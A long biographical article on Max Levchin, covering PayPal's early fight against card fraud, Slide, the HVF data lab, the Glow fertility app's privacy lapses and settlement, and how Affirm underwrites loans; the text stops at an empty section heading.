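# Max Levchin's career, from PayPal to Affirm

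## Illinois, PayPal and the fight against payment fraud, 1991–2002

Max Levchin (born 1975) is a Ukrainian-born American software engineer and entrepreneur. He co-founded the online payment company PayPal and ran its technology until eBay bought it in 2002. He is now chief executive of Affirm, which lends shoppers the price of a purchase at checkout. Between PayPal and Affirm, he founded the social-media company Slide and the data lab HVF, and he has invested in more than 100 startups, according to *Max Levchin, PayPal and Affirm* (Ferriss, 2026). His career matters to the history of data in business because PayPal and Affirm both depend on using past records to decide, within seconds, whether to trust a stranger with money.

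Levchin left Kyiv in 1991 and settled in Chicago, where his family received political asylum, according to the University of Illinois' *Max Levchin* profile. He studied computer science at the university's Urbana-Champaign campus and received his bachelor's degree in 1997. In 1995, he founded SponsorNet New Media with two classmates, Luke Nosek and Scott Banister.

PayPal grew out of a chance meeting in the autumn of 1998, when Levchin, then 23, fell into conversation with the hedge fund manager Peter Thiel after Thiel gave a speech at Stanford (Salon, 2001). Levchin specialized in cryptography, and the company they started, first called Fieldlink and then Confinity, wrote security software for handheld computers such as the PalmPilot, but few people wanted it. In Sequoia Capital's *PayPal*, a podcast episode on the company's early years, Levchin recalled that nobody yet cared about encrypting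 documents on "devices that could barely generate a random number". The founders turned first to payments between handhelds, and then to payments by e-mail over the web.

The e-mail version launched in October 1999. A sender entered the recipient's e-mail address and an amount, and PayPal charged the sender's card and credited the recipient at once. Recipients without an account had to open one to collect the money. Sellers on the auction site eBay quickly adopted the service. PayPal's annual report for 2001, *Form 10-K* (2002), lists 12,000 users at the start of 2000 and 2.2 million accounts six months later. Bonuses of $5 to $10 for joining or referring a friend contributed to this growth.

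Levchin's company merged on 30 March 2000 with Elon Musk's X.com, which had set out to build an internet bank and ran a competing e-mail payment service from the same street in Palo Alto. Levchin became chief technology officer. He now advises founders against mergers of equals because he and Musk each expected the last word on technical matters, and they disagreed over whether to run the service on Windows or Unix. Thiel replaced Musk as chief executive in September 2000. The company took the name PayPal in February 2001, by which time it had spent most of a year fighting fraud.

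### Chargebacks and the delay that hid them

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. According to Visa's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2001), the bank that issued the card returns the transaction to the merchant's bank. If the card was stolen, the cardholder pays nothing and the merchant usually takes the loss. PayPal was in the merchant's position, and its contracts made it responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which an online service could hardly obtain. PayPal also lost cash rather than goods, because a thief could pay himself through the system and withdraw the money.

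In a January 2004 talk at Stanford, published as Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), Levchin said that when somebody warned him and Thiel about chargebacks, or reversed card payments, neither knew the word. After six months without any, they concluded that people were basically honest. He said the first chargebacks typically appear after about six and a half months because of the length of the statement cycle and the time cardholders have to complain.

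Fast growth made the delay worse. PayPal moved $46 million in the first quarter of 2000 and $249 million in the second. Suppose that thieves took exactly 1% in both quarters and that every chargeback arrived three months late. In the second quarter the company would have received chargebacks of about $460,000, left over from the smaller first quarter, and set them against $249 million of payments. Fraud would have seemed to run below 0.2%. (Three months is a fair figure for the illustration: PayPal later reported that it typically booked losses within 90 days.)

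Accounts of how much PayPal was losing to fraud in mid-2000 differ. Levchin told the Stanford audience that the company was losing about $12 million a month in June 2000, and its historian, Jimmy Soni, speaks of more than $10 million a month. PayPal's own accounts record much smaller transaction losses of $2.6 million for the whole of April to June 2000 and $11.0 million for the year. PayPal was moving about $83 million a month that quarter, so a monthly loss of $12 million would have been 14% of that, while Levchin himself put the peak only "well above 1%". The remembered figure may be the company's total burn, since its net loss for the quarter, excluding amortisation and share-based pay, was roughly $10 million a month. PayPal's former marketing director, Eric Jackson, gives a much lower fraud figure of $2,300 an hour in his book *The PayPal Wars*, which Plaid's *PayPal's history of fighting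 fraud* quotes. That is about $1.7 million a month, which agrees with the $5.1 million that PayPal booked for July to September.

Even the lower figure, $5.1 million in losses, was more than twice the company's revenue for the quarter. The card networks could also shut PayPal out. Visa fined merchants with persistent chargeback problems and could eventually bar them. MasterCard threatened in late 2000 to cut PayPal off unless it changed some of its practices, according to a PayPal securities filing quoted in ruk.ca's *More on PayPal*.

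### Stopping automated sign-ups

Much of the theft depended on opening accounts in bulk. The best-documented case is that of Vasiliy Gorshkov, a hacker from Chelyabinsk whom a Seattle jury convicted in 2001. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, he and a partner wrote programs that registered thousands of e-mail addresses and opened a PayPal account for each, using a random identity and a stolen card. Other programs let them act as both seller and winning bidder in the same eBay auction and pay themselves with stolen cards. Investigators found more than 56,000 card numbers on their computers. Other fraudsters used scripts just to collect the sign-up bonuses.

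Levchin wanted every new user to solve a puzzle that was easy enough that honest people wouldn't give up, but hard enough that thieves couldn't write programs to solve it. The engineer David Gausebeck remembered from his computer vision classes that reading text is easy for people and hard for machines. So the sign-up page showed a picture of characters distorted with squiggly lines, and the site opened an account only if the visitor typed them correctly. Levchin bought every boxed text-recognition program he could find at a local electronics shop and checked that none could read the pictures. The Gausebeck-Levchin test was one of the first commercial uses of what is now called a CAPTCHA.

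Levchin says that the rate of new accounts immediately fell by half, and that this matched the share the company already believed to be fraudulent. A fraudster who had been sending him taunting e-mails replied with an obscenity. The quarterly totals do not show the drop, however. PayPal added about 1.4 million accounts in the second quarter of 2000 and 1.5 million in the third, so either the drop was brief or honest sign-ups soon made up for it.

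Thieves could still open accounts by hand despite the test, so PayPal added other checks. Users had to prove that a bank account was theirs by reporting the amounts of two deposits, each between 1 and 99 cents, which together made a four-digit code. The company also cut the maximum payment from $500 to $250, according to *Busting the Web Bandits*, a July 2001 Newsweek article. These measures did not help once stolen money was moving between accounts, so PayPal also needed a way to see where it went.

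### Drawing the flow of money

In US patent 7,249,094, PayPal's *System and method for depicting on-line transactions*, Levchin and a colleague, Frezza, set out a way to detect payment fraud. They started from the premise that a single payment, looked at alone, may give little or no sign of fraud, and that the evidence lies in its connections.

The software first picks a suspect transaction. Grounds for suspicion include an amount just under the limit, a large withdrawal, heavy activity on a new account, or a chain of accounts in which each merely passes on the sum it received. The software then traces the money back to its sources and forward to its destinations, and it can also follow other money that passed through the same accounts. It draws the results as a graph in which each card, account or withdrawal is a node and each transfer is a line joining two nodes. A node's shape shows its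 type, while a line's thickness shows the amount and its colour shows when the transfer took place. An analyst compares the graph with known patterns of fraud, asks for more tracing if needed, and decides whether to freeze the money.

In an invented example, a thief has five stolen card numbers and six new PayPal accounts, A to F. He charges $240 to each card, using a different account from A to E each time, and forwards all the money to F. Then he asks PayPal to pay out the $1,200 in F. The software selects the case because a new account is requesting a large withdrawal. Tracing backward, it finds five transfers into F and one card behind each. The drawing has twelve nodes (five cards, six accounts and a withdrawal) joined by eleven lines, all in one colour because everything happened in a single afternoon. It shows five separate chains meeting at F, with no money leaving them on the way.

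An honest seller could also receive $1,200 from five customers, but the payments would probably come over several weeks, so the lines would differ in colour, and the customers' accounts would have dealings with other people. If the analyst freezes F in time, PayPal keeps the $1,200; otherwise, it learns of the theft when five chargebacks arrive and F is already empty.

Other drawings are less clear. If a card pays into one account, that account pays a second, and the second makes a withdrawal, the drawing may show a theft or someone settling a debt. The analyst can then add the network addresses behind the transfers. If a single computer made all of them, the two account holders are probably the same person.

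PayPal's software narrowed down the transactions to review, and analysts judged those that remained. Levchin and Frezza allowed for automation and thought computers well suited to the first sorting. They objected to going further partly because fraud keeps changing and partly because computing power was limited. With more than 100,000 transactions a day, they wrote, comparing every part of every connected set with every known pattern might be beyond existing machines. A set of just 20 connected payments has over a million possible subsets. People could not do the work alone either, because in mid-2001 PayPal had 75 anti-fraud staff for about 180,000 transactions a day, or 2,400 each.

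### Igor

PayPal's best-known anti-fraud program was called Igor, after a Russian criminal who had plagued the service. In a press release, PayPal (2002) quoted Levchin as saying that it makes complex patterns of transactions "transparent to our fraud analysts". This description closely resembles the method in the patent, but neither document connects the two, and Igor may have been broader or different. The annual report distinguishes Igor, which watched the relationships between accounts and transactions after bad money had entered the system, from a second program, Ilya, which tried to stop such money from entering or leaving.

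Newsweek reported two of the warning signs Igor used: payments that repeatedly came close to the maximum, and a ZIP code that did not match the account's telephone area code. John Kothanek, a former Marine Corps investigator, suggested many of the ideas for Igor. In one case, Igor flagged an account that was receiving an unusual number of $350 payments. Kothanek's team traced it to a website that had allegedly sold 3,000 PlayStation 2 consoles during a shortage and delivered none.

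Rules based on signs like these are written by hand. An investigator notices a habit of thieves, and a programmer turns it into an instruction. Machine-learning software instead derives its rules for predicting an outcome from past examples. A company might give it 100,000 old payments, with details such as the amount, the age of the account and the hour, and whether a chargeback followed. The program adjusts the weight it gives to each detail until its predictions fit the known outcomes as well as possible, and it can then score a new payment for risk. It may pick up combinations that no investigator would think to write down. But it needs outcomes to learn from, and in card fraud those arrive months late, while a human analyst can act on a new trick the first time it appears.

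By 2001 Visa was already offering banks a service that scored transactions with neural networks, a form of machine learning. PayPal reported using "internally developed behavioral scores" alongside third-party software, and some of those scores may well have come from statistical models. It is unclear whether Igor itself used machine learning. Levchin declined to explain its methods at Stanford because PayPal was still using them.

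PayPal's efforts to stop fraud also harmed honest users. Before Igor, PayPal put holds on every account that looked suspicious and investigated them one at a time, which according to Newsweek led to a huge backlog, a flood of complaints and a reprimand from the local Better Business Bureau. An article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Terrific overview of PayPal and* (2001) instead blames an early, overzealous version of Igor, which prompted staff to shut off many legitimate users, who then could not get through to customer service. Freezes were more alarming because PayPal was not a bank; one banking consultant told Salon that its arrangements were "banking circa 1928". The problem continued after Levchin left the company. According to Plaid, PayPal later agreed to pay about $3.2 million to settle a class action by users locked out of their accounts between 2006 and 2015. A fraud loss rate does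 not measure this harm, because freezing an honest user's account adds nothing to fraud losses.

### How far fraud fell

The fraud rate is the money lost to fraud as a percentage of all money moved. Levchin gave several rates at Stanford, and the transcript dates two of them, 0.55% and 0.37%, to the end of 2001. The 0.55% figure must be for the end of 2000, because he next gave a figure for mid-2001, and PayPal's accounts show a loss rate of 0.61% for the last quarter of 2000.

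| Period | Fraud rate, Stanford eCorner talk | Loss rate, PayPal accounts | Loss per $100 moved, from the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | – | 1.04% | $1.04 |
| July–September 2000 | – | 1.21% | $1.21 |
| October–December 2000 | 0.55% (date corrected) | 0.61% | $0.61 |
| April–June 2001 | 0.49% | 0.33% | $0.33 |
| October–December 2001 | 0.37% | 0.42% | $0.42 |

The 2001 rates in the third column are PayPal's booked losses divided by its payment volume. All the figures are the company's own, and the two series measure slightly different things, since the booked losses also cover sellers who failed to deliver and bank transfers that bounced. The series differ noticeably for mid-2001, but both show PayPal's losses falling from more than $1 to about 40 cents on every $100 it moved. At the worst quarter's rate, PayPal would have lost about $28 million more on the $3.5 billion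 it handled in 2001 than it did at that year's average rate of 0.42%.

Better detection was only part of the reason PayPal's loss rate fell. The company was also persuading customers to pay from bank accounts, which carried less risk of chargebacks and cost it far less to process than card payments. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, the share of volume that came from cards fell from 74% to 57%. If all losses had come from cards, and cards had stayed equally risky, that shift alone would have cut the loss rate from 1.21% to about 0.93%. The actual rate fell to 0.61%. On this rough estimate, the change in funding explains a little under half of the fall, and the new controls could explain much of the rest.

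Levchin's comparisons with the rest of the industry are harder to accept. He put average online losses at about 1% and called PayPal's rate better than anyone had seen. Visa told Congress that the fraud rate was 0.15% on transactions where the card was not present, and that all chargebacks on internet purchases, including those for billing mistakes, came to about 0.5%. These rates are not strictly comparable with PayPal's, but they are not evidence that its 0.37% was a record. Levchin's later figures also conflict with each other. At Stanford in 2004 he said the rate was 0.27% and still falling, yet he told Sequoia that it was already down to 0.19% when he left PayPal.

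### "A risk management company"

Levchin concluded from all this that PayPal was fundamentally "a security company, a risk management company". Moving money was a commodity, he told the Stanford audience. Card processing had existed for 20 years and electronic bank transfers since the 1970s, and PayPal had put an attractive web page on top. PayPal's underlying system judged, almost instantly, whether the money a person was sending was really theirs.

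The accounts give his argument some support. In 2001 PayPal collected about $2.87 in fees on every $100 it moved, spent $1.35 on processing and lost 42 cents, which left $1.10 for everything else. At the loss rate of the previous summer, it would have kept 31 cents. But charging fees mattered at least as much to the business as catching thieves, because fees had changed even more than losses. In 2000, when the service was free for much of the year, fees brought in only 67 cents per $100.

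People often credit Levchin with the claim that fraudsters drove out PayPal's rivals, but Commoncog's *PayPal*, which labels the speakers in the Stanford talk, attributes it to Thiel. Thiel said that as the criminals improved, they got better at destroying PayPal's competitors, so when PayPal raised its prices, the customers who left in protest found nowhere else to go and came back. Levchin made a milder version of the point in 2002, when he spoke of avoiding "the same fate as many competitors". Newsweek gave the claim some support, reporting that widespread abuse had led eMoneyMail, PayMe and PayPlace to close or cut back sharply. But investors had also stopped funding internet companies in 2000, which would have put some weak rivals out of business even without fraud.

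eBay's own payment service, Billpoint, survived as a competitor. PayPal estimated that about 25% of eBay auctions accepted Billpoint at the end of 2001, while 71% accepted PayPal. PayPal turned down an offer of close to $1 billion from eBay that winter and went public in February 2002 at $13 a share. In July, with Levchin's team worn out by the competition, PayPal agreed to sell to eBay for $1.5 billion.

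## Slide, company boards and the HVF data lab, 2004–2015

After PayPal, Levchin wanted to work on anything except financial services. He told Ferriss that he could not let his second act be overshadowed by his first, and he described the next seven years as "meandering through the desert". With backing from Thiel, he started a lab named MRL Ventures after his initials. In *Max Levchin talks about data, sensors and the plan for his new startup(s)*, Malik counts ten startups from the lab, including two successes: the review site Yelp and the social-media company Slide, which Levchin ran himself.

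### Slide

Slide, which dates from 2004 or 2005 depending on the source, began as a service for sharing photo slideshows. Users arranged pictures on Slide.com and put the slideshow on a MySpace profile or a blog, where visitors could see it. Levchin had first thought of showing the pictures on the computer desktop. In VatorNews' *Max Levchin: Change is the key to success* (2013), he said that moving from the desktop to the browser was the key thing for Slide.

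Slide later wrote small applications that ran inside Facebook. Top Friends let people rank their friends and display the list on their profiles, and SuperPoke let them throw virtual sheep at each other. Adweek's *Top Facebook Application Developer Slide Building Virtual Goods Business, Payment Platform* reported that Slide reached more than 155 million people a month across all networks but had only about 24 million active users on Facebook. The larger figure probably included people who only saw a slideshow on a friend's page.

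Slide struggled to make money from this audience. Investors put in $50 million in 2008 at a valuation of about $500 million, and Slide opened a New York office to sell advertising. That June it stopped making new Facebook applications to focus on earning more from its existing ones. The Next Web's *Slide says ‘NO MORE’ Facebook Applications* (2008) treated this as a bad sign, since even the most popular applications seemed to be struggling to sell their advertising space. Slide turned next to virtual goods. In SuperPoke! Pets, players raised an animal and spent a virtual currency on it. Such goods cost almost nothing to copy, so a small number of keen players can pay for everyone else. But a November 2009 news article, *Will virtual goods bring Slide profitability next year?*, still described profitability as a future prospect.

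Slide also depended on networks it did not control. On 26 June 2008 Facebook removed Slide's Top Friends application because a security hole let outsiders see other Facebook users' personal information, VentureBeat reported. The application came back on 5 July, according to Adweek's *Looking Back at Apps Affected by Facebook's Recent Policy Enforcements*. Facebook later built a similar feature into every profile, the Los Angeles Times (2010) noted. Meanwhile the games company Zynga overtook Slide with FarmVille and Mafia Wars. Speaking to Om Malik in November 2010, Levchin drew two lessons from this: advertising pays only at great scale, and a platform judges a developer by what the developer adds to it.

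Google bought Slide in August 2010. It did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at $182 million, plus $46 million in bonuses to keep the staff. The $182 million was a little over a third of Slide's 2008 valuation and about an eighth of what eBay had paid for PayPal. In 2007, David Weiden, one of Slide's investors, had said that Levchin would regard even a $1.5 billion sale as "abject failure". Berkens recalled the remark in *TechCrunch: Google Buys Slide.com For Just $182 Million* (2010).

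### The Google year and the boards

Levchin became a vice president of engineering at Google and helped lead its social-media work. Google let Slide run largely on its own, and Slide often released products without Google's name on them. It also released applications for Apple's phones before making versions for Google's Android system. In August 2011, a week after Slide opened a photo-sharing application called Photovine to the public, Google closed the business. Levchin left, but most of the 125 employees stayed. Los Angeles Times' *Google shuts down Slide, Max Levchin departs* (2011) suggested that Slide's preference for rival platforms and chief executive Larry Page's drive to cut side projects may have contributed to the closure. Google's own social network, Google+, had by then drawn more than 20 million visitors. In BCG's *A Conversation with PayPal Cofounder Max Levchin*, Levchin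 explained his departure by saying, "I am not really big-company material."

In *Working Hard & Staying Humble* (2021), an interview that seems to date from about 2014, Levchin told the journalist Sarah Lacy that Slide would always have disappointed because he did not care about games. Colleagues with far less stock cared more about the products than he did. He had also wanted Slide to be bigger than PayPal, which led him to steer "a few times towards valuation as a target" when he should have been asking whether the products improved anyone's life. The sale relieved him mainly because he had exhausted his team.

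His account is incomplete, because even a founder who loved games would have depended on Facebook, which could switch off a leading product for nine days and then copy it. But Zynga also depended on Facebook and overtook Slide there, so that dependence can't fully explain what happened to Slide either.

Levchin was chairman of Yelp from its founding until July 2015, and in 2012 he was its largest shareholder, with more than 7 million shares. He was a director of the note-taking company Evernote from 2006 to 2016 and of Yahoo from December 2012 to December 2015. By 2013 he was also chairman of Kaggle, where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a company's data.

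### HVF and data from the physical world

When Levchin left Google, his wife pointed out that he had spent five or six years on media and entertainment without liking either. He wrote an essay about what he was good at and decided that he was happiest when "swimming in data". This led to HVF, a lab whose initials stand for "Hard, Valuable, Fun". Malik says it started in 2011, while BCG says 2012. Levchin says he spent about half a year looking for uses for data before he looked for problems that data could solve, which may explain the different dates. He considered food, health, education, energy and finance.

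Levchin paid for HVF himself and employed about a dozen engineers, who built prototypes and turned the best into separate companies. He wanted to escape what he called the four-year cycle of Silicon Valley, in which investors and employees start to quit if a startup has shown no returns after four years. He kept PayPal's idea of dividing work between people and computers. He told BCG that people are good at recognising patterns and computers at processing data, so the first step with any problem is to decide which parts suit each.

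Levchin explained the reasoning behind HVF in January 2013 at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. He said many big-data companies were working on problems that weren't big enough. He saw the next opportunity in "analog" data, meaning measurements of physical things, such as where a car is, how warm a room is or how fast somebody drives. Cheap sensors and wireless networks had made these measurements easy to collect. He called the real world "painfully inefficient", according to The Next Web's *Geeking out on data* (2013).

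Levchin's main evidence was Uber, in which he had invested. He argued that the change came from phones, which now reported where each car was and who wanted a ride, and not from a sudden surplus of black cars. A central computer queued the requests, matched them with drivers and collected feedback in real time, so cars that used to stand idle carried passengers. He thought the same method would work for many other things with spare capacity. His suggestions ranged from practical ones, such as hiring off-duty police officers as guards, to ones that sound like jokes, such as a market in "dynamically priced priests and therapists" or renting out people's brains while they slept.

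### Car insurance by the trip

Levchin ended the talk with a hypothetical example of how data could price risk. On a Saturday morning, he straps his two toddlers into their car seats. Strain gauges in the wheels detect the extra weight and report it to his insurer through his phone, and the insurer raises that day's premium by a few dollars. A few hours later, the car's GPS shows that he drove only two miles to the park, never sped and obeyed every sign. The insurer cuts his rate, and several competitors offer him a deal.

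For example, using invented numbers, suppose the insurer normally charges $3 a day. With the children aboard, it expects a 50-mile family outing and allows 10 cents a mile for possible claims, so the price rises to $5. The car then covers only two miles, which should cost the insurer 20 cents at the same rate. The insurer can refund most of the premium, and a competitor that sees the record could offer $1 a day and still expect a profit. An insurer can learn little about how well somebody drives from one quiet morning, but a year of such records would be a much better guide than his age and postcode.

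The venture capitalist Albert Wenger replied a few weeks later in *A (Slight) Misunderstanding About Insurance*, a post on his blog Continuations. He noted that some insurers already gave discounts based on sensor data, and he warned that insurance stops working if insurers sort people too finely. His example was a ski resort whose rescue helicopter costs €30,000 a day. Of 20,000 skiers, half buy rescue insurance at €3 each, which covers the cost exactly. Then a phone app identifies the 80% who ski safely, and the resort charges them €1. The 8,000 safe skiers with insurance pay €8,000 in total, so the 2,000 risky ones must pay the other €22,000, or €11 each. If half of them refuse, the resort is €11,000 short.

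Wenger's arithmetic is right, but his result depends on the helicopter costing the same however many people buy insurance. Most of a car insurer's costs are claims, and its claims fall when a risky driver leaves. The last column of this table shows his example reworked on that basis, with expected claims of €1 for each safe skier and €11 for each risky one.

| Scheme | Insured skiers | Money collected | Cost with Wenger's helicopter | Cost if each skier brings their own claims |
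|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays €3 | 8,000 safe, 2,000 risky | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Safe pay €1, risky pay €11 | 8,000 safe, 2,000 risky | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Same prices, half the risky skiers leave | 8,000 safe, 1,000 risky | €19,000 | €30,000 | €19,000 |
| Everyone pays €3, half the safe skiers leave | 4,000 safe, 2,000 risky | €18,000 | €30,000 | €26,000 |

With ordinary claims, the scheme with separate prices still balances after half the risky skiers leave. A single price is more fragile because safe customers can switch to a competitor that charges them less, leaving the insurer with the expensive ones. An insurer with good sensors could therefore be safer than one without them. Even in Wenger's version, the €1 price might attract some of the 8,000 previously uninsured safe skiers. If all of them joined, the shortfall would drop from €11,000 to €3,000.

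Wenger was right, though, that individual prices do not in themselves save money. In the table's second row, the safe skiers pay €16,000 less and the risky ones pay €16,000 more, while the total cost stays the same. Some of those now charged €11 will go without insurance, which is a serious loss if they are the most likely to need rescue. Wenger's remedy was to make insurance compulsory, which would bring the price down to €1.50 for all 20,000 skiers. He also argued that the real gains come when sensors prevent accidents, for instance if a car that detects toddlers will not go above a certain speed.

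Only part of Levchin's example passes this test. A discount for short trips and legal speeds gives drivers a reason to drive less and more slowly, which should reduce crashes. But a parent can avoid a surcharge for having children in the car only by leaving them at home. The Uber argument is stronger, because using a car that would have stood empty saves money without making anyone else pay more. Individual pricing is hardest to defend where people cannot change their risk, as with many illnesses, and HVF's next company was in health.

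### Glow

HVF's first spin-out was the lender Affirm. The second was Glow, a phone app for women trying to conceive, which Levchin introduced at a conference in May 2013. Its team came from Slide's former office in China, and Mike Huang ran the company with Levchin as executive chairman. Levchin told Lacy that Glow was "fundamentally" a health insurance venture. It would start with fertility and later try to reinvent health insurance for women, on the principle that an insurer who knows more about a risk can price it more accurately.

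A user entered the dates of her periods, her body temperature and the state of her cervical mucus, and Glow suggested the best days to try for a baby. An egg survives for about a day after ovulation and sperm for up to five, so a couple has roughly six fertile days in each cycle. Body temperature rises slightly after ovulation, too late to help in that cycle, but past readings help predict the next ovulation. If a woman's temperature had risen on day 16 of each of the last several cycles, a program would predict ovulation around day 15 and suggest days 10 to 15. Cervical mucus changes before ovulation, so those changes can help correct the estimate if the current cycle runs early or late.

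It is unclear how much Glow improved its users' chances of conceiving. Levchin conceded to BCG that it "only helps a little bit", and he gave no figures. Most couples who try for a year conceive without an app, so a fair test would compare Glow's users with similar couples who were trying without it. Levchin argued that even a little help was "infinitely better" than the lack of insurance cover for in-vitro fertilisation, but an app that picks the right day can't replace that treatment for a woman whose fallopian tubes are blocked.

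Glow also collected far more than it needed to predict ovulation. By the time California sued the company, the app's daily log covered more than 40 health signals, including sex drive and pain during sex. Users could record miscarriages, abortions and diagnosed causes of infertility, and import their complete medical records.

In 2016 the testing organisation Consumer Reports found that strangers could get at much of this. Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Finds Serious Security Flaws In Fertility App Glow* (2016) described three flaws:

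- Glow let a user link her account to a partner's, but it accepted link requests without asking her. Someone else could connect to her account and read her data without her knowing.
- Posts on Glow's forums carried hidden data that the app did not display, including the writer's full name, e-mail address, date of birth, location and recent health entries. Anyone with simple software for inspecting network traffic could read it.
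- The app asked for the old password before it accepted a new one, but Glow's servers never checked the answer. An attacker could set a new password for someone else's account and log in.

In *Glow Pregnancy App Exposed Women to Privacy Threats, Consumer Reports Finds*, Beilinson wrote that exploiting the partner flaw required "no hacking skills at all" and warned that stalkers could use what they found. Glow fixed the problems quickly after Consumer Reports raised them in July 2016, and told users to update the app and change their passwords. The company called the risk from the partner feature low. In The Verge's *Fertility app Glow warns users of security loophole*, Glow said that less than 0.15% of its four million users, or under 6,000 people, might be affected, and that it had no evidence that anyone's data had been compromised. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, since a woman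 whose account had accepted a stranger without alerting her would have had little reason to complain.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 17 September 2020, alleged "serious basic security failures" at Glow from 2013 to 2016. It covered the partner feature and the password flaw, which it dated from November 2014 to July 2016, but not the forum posts. It treated Glow as a health care provider because state law applies medical confidentiality rules to apps that store medical information. It also accused the company of misleading users, since Glow's privacy policies had promised "industry standard" protection.

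Glow settled without admitting liability, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2020). The company agreed to pay $250,000 in eight instalments over two years, or about six cents for each of the four million users it had in 2016. The state had asked for up to $2,500 per violation, so the payment equals the maximum penalty for 100 violations. The other terms were more demanding. Glow had to get a user's clear consent before sharing her data, require a second proof of identity for password changes, and send the state yearly privacy and security assessments for two years. It also had to consider how a lapse could expose women in particular to threats such as cyberstalking. Most of these duties expired after three years.

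In *Glow & Eve by Glow*, a review published after the settlement, the Mozilla Foundation advised people to choose another app because it did not believe they could trust Glow with their privacy. Levchin was still Glow's chairman in June 2026.

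## Founding Affirm and how it decides on a loan, 2012–2024

Levchin had avoided finance since PayPal, but the idea of using data to change how people get credit brought him back, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hard, Valuable, Fun*. He also liked heavily regulated industries because he thought hard work and careful thinking mattered more there than a better marketing slogan.

Affirm came out of HVF in 2012. Lightspeed, one of Affirm's first investors, lists three founders on its page *Affirm*: Levchin, Jeff Kaditz, who became chief technology officer, and Nathan Gettings, who had co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. Fortune (2015) named the same three. Other accounts add the entrepreneur Alex Rampell. He held none of the executive posts that Lightspeed lists, which may be why some sources leave him out.

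Sources also differ on when Levchin became chief executive. Affirm's January 2021 share prospectus dates his appointment to 2012, but Jewish Business News' *Max Levchin pulls Affirm out of the incubator* reported that he appointed himself in 2014, when Affirm left HVF with $45 million in new funding. He may have led the company informally before taking the title.

Affirm began as a way to pay by phone. According to The Green Sheet's *PayPal co-founder continues innovation* (2013), it was first called Expedite, and shoppers proved who they were by logging in through Facebook. They then had 30 days to pay the bill at no extra charge. PYMNTS's *PayPal Co-Founder Max Levchin Launches mCommerce Firm* named the florist 1-800-Flowers as the first merchant and quoted Levchin calling the service a "digital tab".

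By June 2014 shoppers could use Affirm to spread the cost over several payments. This type of loan, offered at checkout for a single purchase, is now known as buy now, pay later. Affirm had only four retailers at the time, but its loans already ranged from tens of dollars to more than $10,000.

### More data than a FICO score

The FICO score, the standard US credit score, is a number computed from a person's borrowing record. Lenders can learn little from it about people who have hardly borrowed. According to Fortune (2015), Levchin wanted to serve students, new citizens and others whom the score put at a disadvantage.

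Affirm's main claim was that it could judge such people by using far more data. In *How PayPal co-founder Max Levchin hopes to reinvent online payments (again)*, Mangalindan (2014) reported that Affirm weighed tens of thousands of pieces of information about each applicant, compared with the five categories behind a FICO score. For example, a Facebook profile helped prove an applicant's identity, while several closures of a mobile phone account were a warning sign.

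The comparison overstates Affirm's advantage, because each FICO category, such as payment history, summarises many entries in a credit file. Affirm's later figures are also much smaller. In its prospectus, the company said it turned five basic inputs into just over 200 data points to assess a new customer's credit risk. It had built its models on more than a billion data points from 7.5 million loans, or roughly 130 per loan. Its 2025 account of underwriting mentions neither Facebook nor phone accounts. Affirm may have found that such details predicted little, or the 2014 figure may have counted something different. US lenders must also tell applicants why they were rejected, and it would be awkward to cite the lack of a Facebook profile.

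A fair test of Levchin's claim would require lending to a broad group of applicants and then checking whether Affirm's score or the FICO score better predicted who repaid. The prospectus offers weaker evidence. A survey found that Affirm approved 20% more customers than comparable products, and its delinquency rate (the share of loans behind on payments) averaged about 1.1% over three years. But more than a quarter of its revenue in the last of those years came from buyers of expensive exercise equipment, who may have been safer borrowers than most.

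Another limit of models is that a lender that rejects everyone with a thin credit record never learns which of them would have repaid. In Mixpanel's *In Data We Trust*, a 2016 interview, Levchin proposed making some of those loans anyway and treating the losses as "paying tuition", as PayPal had done with fraud. He suggested spending perhaps half a million dollars a year on very risky loans. If those loans averaged $500 and half the borrowers repaid nothing, that budget would cover the losses on 2,000 loans, and the lender would find 1,000 good customers whom others had turned away.

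Levchin told Mixpanel that fraud is "people lying to you", while bad credit is mostly "people lying to themselves". A borrower may intend to repay but not have the money, so checking identities, which was a large part of how PayPal fought fraud, is only a first step for a lender.

### A loan from checkout to repayment

In late 2025, five US senators asked Affirm how its loans work, and Affirm described the process in its reply. A shopper chooses Affirm at checkout, and a new customer opens an account by giving a few personal details. Affirm runs a "soft" credit check, which does not affect the person's credit score. Within seconds, the shopper sees a decision and, if approved, a choice of payment plans.

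A partner bank usually makes the loan, and Affirm then buys it from the bank. Cross River Bank made most of the loans in 2020. Celtic Bank and Lead Bank have since replaced it, according to company risk factors reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. The merchant gets its money up front, minus a fee, and the customer repays Affirm.

Affirm earns money from merchants, customers and investors. Suppose someone buys a $600 sofa and pays over six months. If the loan is interest-free and the merchant's fee is 6%, Affirm pays the merchant $564 and collects $600, which leaves $36. If the customer instead pays interest at 20% a year, the monthly payment is about $106 and Affirm earns about $35 in interest. It can also sell the loan to an investor, often at a gain, and charge a fee for collecting the payments.

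Merchants pay larger fees for interest-free loans because they expect more sales. Affirm's internal study for 2019 found that orders placed with its loans were 85% larger than orders paid for in other ways. That does not prove the loans made people spend more, since shoppers are more likely to borrow when they are buying something expensive.

Affirm charges no late fees, and a missed payment does not increase the interest owed. Customers with overdue payments cannot take out new Affirm loans until they catch up. After 120 days, Affirm may write off the loan as a loss and pass it to a collection agency.

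This makes it expensive to lend to someone who doesn't repay. If the sofa buyer with the 20% loan stops after two payments, Affirm has collected $212 of the $600 it lent. The missing $388 equals the interest on 11 loans repaid in full. Late fees would recover little from someone who has stopped paying, but they let other lenders profit from customers who pay late. In its reply, Affirm cites regulators' figures showing that late fees and similar charges made up more than 13% of the industry's revenue in 2021. Without that income, Affirm depends more on choosing borrowers well.

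Affirm told the senators that it gets "zero business benefit" from lending money that people cannot repay. This is broadly true of the loans it keeps. Affirm has less incentive to avoid bad loans when it sells them, since the investors who buy them may bear the loss, but those investors would soon pay less if borrowers kept defaulting.

### Underwriting each purchase

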